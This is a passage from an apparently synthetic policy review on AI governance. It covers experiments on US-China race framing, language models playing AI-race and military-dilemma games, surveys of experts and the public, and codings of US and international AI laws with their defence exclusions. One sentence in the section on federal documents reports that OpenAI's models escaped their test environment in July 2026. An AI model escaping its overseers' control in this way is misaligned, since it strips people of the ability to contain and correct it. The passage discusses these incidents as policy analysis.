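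Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to a real legislature. It suggests that a story about one man's arrest can get as much of a lawmaker's attention as competition with China. But a click takes a few seconds, an aide may have made it, and each office saw only one of the two framings. The experiment therefore can't show which concern a committee would choose if it had time for only one bill. Engagement was higher in states with less experience of AI policy. State legislators now deal with hundreds of AI bills a year, so similar emails might have less effect today.

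### Does the China argument change opinions?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the China argument. Such a test would involve telling a randomly chosen group that strict rules could make the United States lose its lead, then asking everyone how strictly the government should regulate AI. The closest experiments address somewhat different questions.

An experiment in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gave Americans one of three short news articles or none. One article quoted a security official saying that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. One of these quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI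 and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

The call to stay ahead of China made little difference. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. The Hawking article gave the same warning without the same effect, so the result may depend on the messenger, or it may be chance. On average, participants weakly supported both investment and cooperation, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. GovAI (2019) called the findings of the whole survey, which predates ChatGPT, "more suggestive than conclusive".

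In a newer pilot experiment, *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should restrict or encourage a technology such as AI, and varied who owned it. For the most advanced technology, average support for encouragement was 3.5 if the owner was American and 2.6 if the owner came from a competing country. The sample is too small to support many other conclusions, and the poster's two analyses conflict on whether people prefer technology from a friendly country to a competitor's. If the main result holds up, rivalry makes people want more regulation of the rival's products, which is compatible with any view on rules for American companies.

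Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. The poll had no comparison group that answered without hearing about China, so it can't show whether mentioning China changed voters' answers.

### People in an AI race

The theoretical models assume that competitors weigh the danger of a disaster against the value of winning. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this assumption in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by having pairs of volunteers play a simple race for money.

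In every round, each player chooses Safe, which moves them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves them one and a half. If both play Safe, each earns 1 point that round, and if both play Unsafe, each earns 2. If the choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth on there is a 20% chance after each round that it ends, so it lasts nine on average. The player ahead at the end gets 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner may then lose everything in a setback. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

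Suppose the race lasts nine rounds. If both players always choose Safe, each gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once, against a rival who never does, wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, this player has only a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points. A small risk therefore greatly raises a player's expected score, as long as the other player doesn't copy it. If both choose Unsafe in every round, they tie again, and each can expect about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%.

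Among the 338 people in the main analysis, Unsafe made up 56% of choices in both the 60% and 90% groups, although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90%. People's taste for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand by letting them choose between gambles, did not predict Unsafe play either.

The share of Unsafe choices was higher in the group with the 10% maximum, at 64%. But the researchers added this group later and did not assign people to the three groups at random. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other traits.

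The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people tended to copy their opponents. In their main analysis, players who had chosen Safe in the previous round had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. In the analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure was about 1.3 and could be due to chance.

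The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's opening choice. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to do so again when ahead.

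The experiment supports the idea behind Fudenberg and Koh's model, that competitors watch each other and respond. It is weaker evidence on whether a bigger danger slows a race, because only the winner could suffer a setback in the experiment, whereas a disaster ruins everyone in Gan and Tan's models. The players could not talk, sign an agreement or submit to inspections, so the experiment didn't test the measures that a legislature or a treaty could introduce.

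### Language models in the same race

Companies increasingly let AI systems make decisions, so it matters how these systems behave in a race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) had seven language models play the game and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, and Google's three Gemini models between 73% and 83%.

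The models also reacted differently to the size of the risk. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk for people and for the five models with full figures. The first row is a theoretical benchmark, a simulated population in which higher-earning strategies spread at the expense of the others.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 99% | 98% | 2% |
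| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

People hardly responded to the risk, while the theory predicts a sudden switch between 60% and 90%. The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but much more gradually than the theory predicts. Claude Opus 5, which isn't in the table, almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Each model's figure for each risk level comes from only 20 simulated players.

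A model that matches the human average may still play differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven typical patterns and found all eleven among the human players. Claude Opus 5's games fell into only two, both of which begin with each side playing Safe. If one model advised many companies, they would probably behave more uniformly than human managers do.

Instructions affected the models' choices much more than people's own willingness to take risks affected theirs. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company could therefore make the same model cautious or reckless by changing a sentence in its instructions.

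It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked only a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may do better. The results also don't settle whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. Copies of GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time in races between three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the number of players.

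### Language models in military dilemmas

For a defence ministry, the corresponding worry is that a model would recommend escalation. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short dilemmas in which two sides choose at the same time between two actions. The topics include military escalation, election manipulation and medical malpractice. The language model GPT-5.1 wrote the dilemmas from a catalogue of AI risks and then screened them for realism.

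In one dilemma, the model plays the defence minister of a mid-sized state whose laboratories already fly drones that can kill without human confirmation. The minister and the state's main rival can each commit to verifiable limits or speed up deployment. If only one side speeds up, it gets the best outcome and the other gets the worst. The choice is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by speeding up whatever the other does, yet both do better if both accept limits than if both speed up.

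Cobben and colleagues found that the models failed to choose the action that was best for both sides together in 39% of cases. This figure covers all the topics, so it isn't a rate of military escalation. The models cooperated only 47% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas. In games of "chicken", where neither side wants to back down but both suffer most if nobody does, they made the better choice 77% of the time. So the models mostly held back when a clash would be the worst result for their own side, but often did not when holding back left them open to exploitation.

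Whether the second kind of choice is a failure is debatable. A minister who limits drones without knowing what the rival will do risks the country's security, and many governments would refuse. The benchmark counts this refusal as an error because it weighs both sides' welfare equally. Changes to the situation, such as communication, binding commitments and mediation, improved the results by up to 31%, and mediation worked best. This fits the view that states need institutions to escape such dilemmas, although a mediator in a text prompt is much easier to trust than one between hostile armies.

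The test has no human players, so it can't show whether officers would escalate less than the models. Each model also chose only once, while leaders in a real crisis can send signals, wait and change course over several days. The results are more informative about differences between models. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. As defence minister, Claude chose limits and Grok chose to accelerate, so a ministry that changed its supplier could get the opposite advice on the same question.

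## Surveys of the public, experts and officials

A single law on all four AI problems would need support from people who may care about only one of them. If voters fear for their jobs, experts fear dangerous models and officials fear China, each group might back its own part of the law and resist the rest. Surveys give some idea of how much these groups' concerns differ, but a small change to a question can change which problem respondents rank first.

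### What experts fear and whom they hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI specialists from 37 countries to judge 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds and see each other's ratings and reasons before answering again. This lets people correct misunderstandings without deferring to whoever is most senior. The rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people finished all three. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

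For each risk, each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Someone who put 50 points on level 3, 30 on level 4 and 20 on level 5 would give the risk a severity of 3.7. Harm was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Experts did this for a world without new safeguards and again for one in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table shows the five risks with the highest severity.

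| Risk | Closest of the four problems | Severity without new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | Existential risk | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | International competition | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Military use | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
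| Power centralisation | Societal harm | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | Societal harm | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

All four problems appear in the top five, with almost identical scores, but the survey's categories match them only roughly. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both military autonomous weapons and criminal malware, and "competitive dynamics" covers races between companies as well as between states. The estimated chance of catastrophe from AI that acts against human goals, the risk closest to loss of control, was about 17% without new safeguards and 9% with them.

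With pragmatic efforts, the figure for competitive dynamics fell below those for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%). Experts may think that governments can restrain competition more easily than they can protect jobs. But Saeri and colleagues point out that a high figure has more room to fall, and that experts may have imagined different measures.

The 21% chance of catastrophe includes events that wouldn't threaten anyone's survival, such as a wave of cybercrime costing more than $100 billion. Forecasters in an earlier tournament, which Saeri and colleagues cite, put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at about 3%. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and here they rated their own specialities. The ranking partly compares different groups of people, since 80 experts said they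 knew about power centralisation and 120 about dangerous capabilities.

All the experts could pick, from the full list, the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 27%, followed by power centralisation (24%), and disinformation, loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (22% each). Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. AI specialists therefore don't agree on which risk, extinction or any other, legislators should address first.

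The experts agreed more about who should act. For nearly every risk, they gave high responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They saw users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, but only minimally or moderately responsible. This favours a single law that puts duties on developers, because the same companies would be responsible for most of the risks. The findings are less useful for judging how to govern military use and rivalry between states. The seven kinds of actor included no separate category for armed forces or foreign governments, and national security appeared only as a sector that AI might harm. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask which measures would work, and experts who hold the same company responsible for two risks may still want different rules for each.

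### Which problems worry the public

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 internet users in nine countries, conducted between late January and early March 2026. Besides questions about military AI, the survey asked respondents to rate their agreement with four statements about AI's dangers from 1 to 7. In seven of the countries, the statement about existential threats got the most agreement. American respondents averaged 5.59 for "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity", 5.27 for a statement about losing control over our lives, 5.23 for one about job loss and 5.16 for one about parties manipulating voters.

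It is easier to agree that unchecked AI *could* threaten humanity than that AI is *likely* to cause widespread unemployment, which was the wording of the statement on jobs. The German version of the statement on humanity was that uncontrolled AI *will* be an existential threat, and Germans ranked it third of the four. Wording can't fully explain the rankings, though, because Italians read a "could" version and ranked it last.

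People who agreed with one of the statements also tended to agree with the others. The people who fear extinction therefore seem to be largely the same people who fear job loss. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that reading about extinction does not generally make readers care less about present harms. A law that addressed both would not have to reconcile two opposing groups.

Competition with other countries is harder to combine with the other concerns, because Americans are more likely to see it as something AI helps with. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports an April 2026 poll of 1,001 registered voters. On privacy, 63% said AI hurt and 13% said it helped. On job creation, 56% said it hurt and 21% said it helped. Competitiveness with other countries was the only area where more voters said AI helped (38%) than hurt (32%). Someone who thinks AI hurts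 privacy and jobs but helps competitiveness has a reason to want strict rules to protect the first two and fewer rules to promote the third.

Views of AI also differed by party. Most Republicans in the poll (53%) had a favourable view, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one. Voters that spring were almost evenly split on which party would handle AI better.

In Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, conducted by the same polling firms five months earlier, half of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life. In April, only 33% said it helped people's daily lives, 38% said it hurt them, and 28% said it made no difference. Opinion may have soured over the winter, but the polls can't be used to measure how much because their questions differed, and someone can think AI is a good thing and still see no effect on daily life.

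Most voters have an opinion on AI, but none of these questions measures how much they care about it. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters chose their two most important issues from a list. AI came first for 1% and second for 3%. The cost of living was in the top two for 46%, and national security for 8%.

### What the 2026 midterms showed

Exit polls in November 2026 seem to contradict this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters told NBC News that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, and concludes that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy.

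Other accounts of the polling mention only data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in the NBC poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, 33% called them a "major" factor, and 76% would oppose a new one in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes "AI data centers" as a major factor for over half of voters.

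People have many reasons to dislike a data centre. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on an August survey that asked 1,000 American adults why they opposed one nearby. The most common concern was the environment (28%), followed by quality of life, including noise (15%), distrust of AI and the industry (13%) and the cost of water and electricity (10%). Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans opposed having one in their community. In November, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited construction.

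Views of data centres and of AI are related. CBS News found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed data centres in their communities. But a politician can satisfy many of them by refusing a building permit, which does nothing about biased hiring software, autonomous weapons or loss of control over AI. The vote is therefore better evidence of anger at the industry than of support for any particular AI law.

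"Major factor" is also a broad category, since a voter can put many issues in it. About nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and a similar share said the same of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports CNN results that divide all voters among six issues, none of which is AI. CNN apparently did not offer AI as an answer, so its poll can't show how many voters would have put it first.

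### Military AI in nine countries

The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues covered 1,000 people each in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how autonomously the AI acted. They ranged from analysing satellite images for enemy supply routes to "an AI-controlled defense system" that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

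The table gives the average ratings for three of the uses. The last column shows average agreement, also on a scale of 1 to 7, with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | Analysing satellite images | Finding targets for air strikes | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | "Machines should never" decide on life and death |
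|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

The fully autonomous weapon got the lowest rating in every country, but its rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. Yet people in every country agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions, so many must have accepted both ideas. The statement expresses a principle, while the example describes a *defence* system that attacks *enemy units*. Depending on the wording, an honest poll could therefore give the answer wanted by a campaigner for a ban or by a defence ministry.

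Among the attitudes Jungherr and colleagues examined, the belief that AI benefits society most strongly predicted support across all six uses. Respondents who scored one point higher on that belief rated military uses 0.45 points higher on average, after allowing for their other attitudes, age, gender and education. One more point of hawkishness, meaning readiness to use military force, predicted ratings 0.17 points higher. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons predicted lower support for the fully autonomous weapon but made almost no difference to overall support, so people who reject that weapon don't necessarily object to AI that picks out targets for a human to approve.

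People who saw more danger in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use (0.10 per point), though the researchers had expected them to oppose it. Some may reason that if AI is dangerous and rivals will have it, their own army needs it too, as in a security dilemma. Others may see AI as powerful, for good and ill. The survey was taken at one point in time and can't separate these explanations. Voters who want protection from AI at home won't necessarily support limits on its military use, so a law that leaves out defence, as the EU AI Act does, might lose little of their support.

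Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Distrust of Russia was associated with more support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, as was trust in the United States among Americans and Britons. Trust in China was not clearly associated with support anywhere, even in Taiwan.

Many respondents gave no rating. In France, 28.5% answered "cannot assess" for all six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. Across the survey, people who gave no rating tended to be more opposed to autonomous weapons, so the averages in the table probably overstate support.

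### Officials and trade-offs

Surveys of officials are scarcer and older. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI. Most supported government oversight. Democrats supported it more consistently, but Republican support grew to a majority between the two surveys. Local officials do not vote on chip exports or weapons, so their answers are mainly relevant to societal harm. There seems to be no newer survey in which national legislators rank the four problems.

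Legislators also face choices that most surveys leave out. An expert in the Delphi study could call all 24 risks severe, and a voter can want strict privacy rules, a lead over China and a strong army, but a committee may have to choose among these concerns. Voters did face such a choice in the April 2026 poll that Swartz reported, and most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Unlike those respondents, however, a senator who acts on that preference may have to defend it after a Chinese breakthrough.

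Lawmakers' actions since the midterms suggest that they too would rather not choose between safety and American leadership in AI. According to Lau and colleagues, members of Congress have promised investigations into AI companies, chip sales, data centres and surveillance. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which aims to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership. Its members can all support that aim until they have to vote on a bill that trades some of one for the other.

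## What AI laws and policy documents cover and omit

Researchers compare the thousands of pages of AI laws and policy documents by coding them, which means sorting each document or clause into fixed categories and counting the results. In 2026 one team did this for the United States and another for twenty other jurisdictions. Their counts show which of the four problems governments have written about, in how much detail, and how often the texts are binding. They provide less information about military use, partly because many AI laws contain a scope exclusion, a clause that exempts defence or national security.

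### 684 American documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The documents come from AGORA, an archive maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and include both laws in force and proposals. AGORA usually leaves out general laws that affect AI without addressing it.

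The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each document from 1 to 3 on the same 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk, 2 means it has a few sentences at most and no specific measures, and 3, or "good coverage", means it describes clear measures, usually in a paragraph or more. The project chose this model after comparing several models with human reviewers on six documents, a small test for a method that produced more than 16,000 risk scores for this analysis.

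Hung and colleagues then calculated two figures for each risk. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention it, and depth is the share of those documents that score 3. For example, 332 documents mention security flaws in AI systems, a breadth of 49%, but only 73 of them have good coverage, a depth of 22%.

| Risk | Closest of the four problems | Documents that mention it | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
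| Security flaws in AI systems | Several | 332 (49%) | 22% |
| Competitive dynamics | International competition | 251 (37%) | 16% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | Societal harm | 160 (23%) | 39% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Existential risk | 123 (18%) | 33% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Military use | 112 (16%) | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | Societal harm | 87 (13%) | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Existential risk | 38 (6%) | 26% |
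| Inequality and worse jobs | Societal harm | 36 (5%) | 19% |
| Power centralisation | Societal harm | 21 (3%) | 5% |

The figures for fraud and weapons are less certain than the others because the paper's appendix swaps the descriptions of the two categories. If Claude worked from the swapped descriptions, their figures should be swapped too.

Competitive dynamics is one of only four risks that more than 30% of the federal documents mention. But only 41 of the 251 documents that mention it describe measures to address it in any detail.

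Loss of control gets much less attention. Ten documents (1.5%) have good coverage of AI that pursues its own goals. Dangerous capabilities appear three times as often, perhaps because some of them, such as weapons design, also worry legislators concerned about terrorism. The archive ends in January 2026, before OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment that July.

Among societal harms, discrimination and toxic content appear in few documents, but those documents cover them in relative detail. Toxic content is covered in more depth than any other risk, with good coverage in 17 of 38 documents. Jobs, inequality and the environment get few mentions and little detail, and none of the 16 documents that mention the devaluing of human work and creativity describes clear measures. Hung and colleagues suggest that legislators find it easier to write detailed rules for harms that fit existing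 legal categories, and that questions of who gains and loses from AI are harder to agree on.

### Where the documents and the experts differ

Only one of 684 documents gives good coverage to power centralisation, which Saeri and colleagues' experts placed among the five most severe risks. Hung and colleagues measure a mismatch between how vulnerable sectors of the economy are and how often the documents mention them. The experts had rated each of 14 sectors' vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5. The median rating for finance and insurance was 5 on 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 documents mention that sector. National security is mentioned in 415 and public administration in 392, and more than two-thirds of those documents describe measures in detail.

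To compare the ratings with the documents, Hung and colleagues rescale each rating to run from 0 to 1, then subtract the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. Experts gave finance a 5 for fraud, which becomes 1. Finance appears in 20% of the documents that mention fraud, so the gap is 0.8. When they combine the gaps for all 24 risks, giving extra weight to large ones, finance has the largest gap of any sector. If the calculation also takes depth into account, finance and health care have the largest gaps.

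The gap would be zero only if every document about fraud mentioned banks, which isn't a sensible goal. The size of a gap therefore means little by itself, but the ranking of sectors by gap size is useful.

### Why a mention is not protection

A risk can get little attention in AI documents and still be strictly regulated. Banks and hospitals already have to follow rules that apply whether or not they use AI, and AGORA leaves most of those rules out. Derek Mobley's case against Workday relies on discrimination laws much older than the software he is challenging. The gaps for finance and health care may therefore be smaller in practice than they appear, although Hung and colleagues doubt that general rules cover every new problem, such as algorithms that manipulate markets.

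Documents can also mention a risk often without doing much to protect against it. The study counts a bill that never became law in the same way as a statute, and a narrow research programme in the same way as a major executive order. Some documents tell agencies to draw up a plan for dealing with security flaws but give no criteria for judging it. Even a detailed proposal offers no protection until it passes, and several of the laws in the archive took more than a year to pass, in one case 664 days. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

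### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines individual provisions rather than whole documents, so it can separate binding rules from advice. It covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, from Japan and Britain to Kenya and Peru. None of them hosts a developer of frontier models, so they have to govern models that companies build elsewhere. The researchers found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills published by July 30, 2026.

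They looked for rules in four areas, which roughly follow a model from development to accident:

- risk assessment, meaning duties to look for dangers to a whole sector or society;
- evaluation and verification, meaning tests of what a model does and checks on claims about it;
- prohibitions, and whether anyone watches for breaches;
- reporting of serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption to infrastructure.

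Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all provisions are in binding law. Only the EU has a general law with binding provisions in all four areas. South Korea's Framework Act of 2025 and its enforcement decree require AI companies to assess and manage risks, but the researchers found incident reporting there only in voluntary guidelines for financial firms. Brazil has binding rules for AI in its own courts and for distributors of synthetic campaign material. Australia has binding rules for suppliers of internet services, and India has them for online intermediaries. Japan and Kenya have provisions in all four areas, but none are in binding law. Chile and Nigeria have only proposals, and South Africa has nothing that met the researchers' criteria.

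Schwab and colleagues write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated. This doesn't quite match their detailed findings, which list Article 30 of the South Korean act as a binding duty that extends to developers. Either way, such duties are very rare.

The rules on existential risk are the weakest. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 ban a particular use of AI, 24 ban a capability and 13 ban an outcome. A regulator can test for a banned capability before release, but can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. One prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns hacking ability. Rules on loss of control differ from place to place. Emirati ethics guidance rules out AI that hurts or deceives people on its own, an assessment framework in New South Wales includes a question about whether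 a system can be shut down, and India's guidelines state that a human should approve critical actions. More than half of the prohibitions don't identify who would detect a breach.

The count of binding rules may understate how much companies comply. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies given ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey". Schwab and colleagues also acknowledge that they built their four areas partly from the EU's own law, which helps explain why the EU does best.

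The twenty-jurisdiction study covers only civilian rules because many of the AI laws it examines exclude defence and national security. Governments regulate these fields separately, often in documents they don't publish, so a researcher who finds no rules on military AI can't tell whether there are none or whether they are secret. Any count of them would be too low by an unknown amount. Hung and colleagues' figures for national security also omit classified documents.

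### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Eleven states from outside the organisation, including the United States, Canada and Japan, joined the negotiations. Parties must have measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risk assessment and remedies for victims. They must also consider whether to ban certain uses.

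The duties in the Council of Europe's AI convention apply in full to public authorities. For companies, a state may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes this difference to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

The convention deals mainly with societal harm. It has no rules on rivalry between states, and Schwab and colleagues found that it does not mention loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. A state could therefore argue that the convention does not cover an unreleased model's escape from a laboratory, at least until the escape threatens human rights.

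### Defence, national security and "solely"

The Council of Europe's AI convention has separate clauses on defence and national security, while the EU and South Korea exclude only systems used solely for those purposes. Quotations from the convention below come from the *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), and the South Korean clause is paraphrased.

| Text | Wording of the exclusion | What it places outside |
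|---|---|---|
| Convention, on defence | "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" | The whole subject of defence |
| Convention, on national security | States need not cover activities "related to the protection of its national security interests" | Certain activities, if the state chooses |
| EU AI Act | Systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Systems with no civilian purpose |
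| South Korea's Framework Act | AI used solely for defence or national security, as specified by presidential decree | Systems with no civilian purpose that the government has listed |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | None | Nothing |

Suppose an army buys software to rank applicants for office jobs, and banks use the same product. Under the convention's defence clause, a government could argue that everything about the army, including its hiring, relates to defence. To use the national security clause, it would have to connect the hiring with a security interest. The supplier could not rely on the exemptions in the EU and South Korean laws, because the banks' use is civilian. But a separate version built only for the army could fall outside those laws.

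Japan's 2025 AI act has less need of a defence exclusion because it would do little to constrain a defence ministry. It relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for companies (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*).

### The case for and against the exclusions

One argument for exclusions is that the body writing the rules may lack authority over the excluded area. The Council of Europe (2024) explains in its official commentary that the drafters took the defence clause from its founding statute, which places defence outside its work. Exclusions also make agreement easier, and SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* calls them "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". Armies have reasons for secrecy too, since a published risk assessment could show an enemy where a system fails.

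International law still covers what the convention leaves out, as it does with the EU Act's exclusion. The commentary notes that security services must respect human rights treaties. A state that uses AI for surveillance on security grounds therefore needs a legal basis, and the surveillance must be necessary and proportionate.

Critics object that governments can interpret national security too broadly. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security clause a "blanket exemption" and argues that the convention's unclear scope endangers its purpose. ECNL's *Potential loopholes in new European legislation*, written with the campaign Stop Killer Robots, warns that governments could use intrusive AI whenever they invoke national security.

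"Blanket" is too strong a word for the convention's national security exception if courts and governments follow the commentary, which limits the exception to activities that actually relate to national security, and only "insofar" as they do. Under that reading, the convention still covers ordinary police work, as well as dual-use systems when they are used for other purposes. But the commentary is not an authoritative interpretation, and the convention refers to each state's own security interests. A conference of the convention's members would oversee it, but cannot impose penalties.

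The exclusions matter more for existential risk. If a state trained a frontier model solely for its armed forces, the model could fall outside the convention, the EU AI Act and the South Korean act, however dangerous it was. International law would still apply to how the armed forces used the model, but its treaties were not written to make developers test whether they can shut a model down. The project might also be more rushed than a civilian one if the government thought a rival was close behind.

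Even with the concessions, the convention has more signatures than ratifications. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, and Albania signed in June 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The European Parliament backed ratification by 455 votes to 101, as Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* reports, and the EU ratified on May 15, 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from the Council's member states, and by September only the EU had ratified.

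Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) gives two reasons for the delay in ratifying the treaty. Ratification can require a vote in parliament and changes to national law, whereas a signature lets a government show support with little effort. Governments may also be wary of the conference of members, which would start work once the treaty was in force and could gradually decide what the treaty's broad principles require.

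## The European Union's attempt at one comprehensive law

Unlike the Council of Europe's convention, the EU AI Act is in force, binds companies directly and carries heavy fines. It applies to anyone who sells an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese developers. The Act is the best test so far of whether one statute can deal with many AI risks, but it is recent, and legislators have already rewritten part of it.

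### From a list of uses to rules for models

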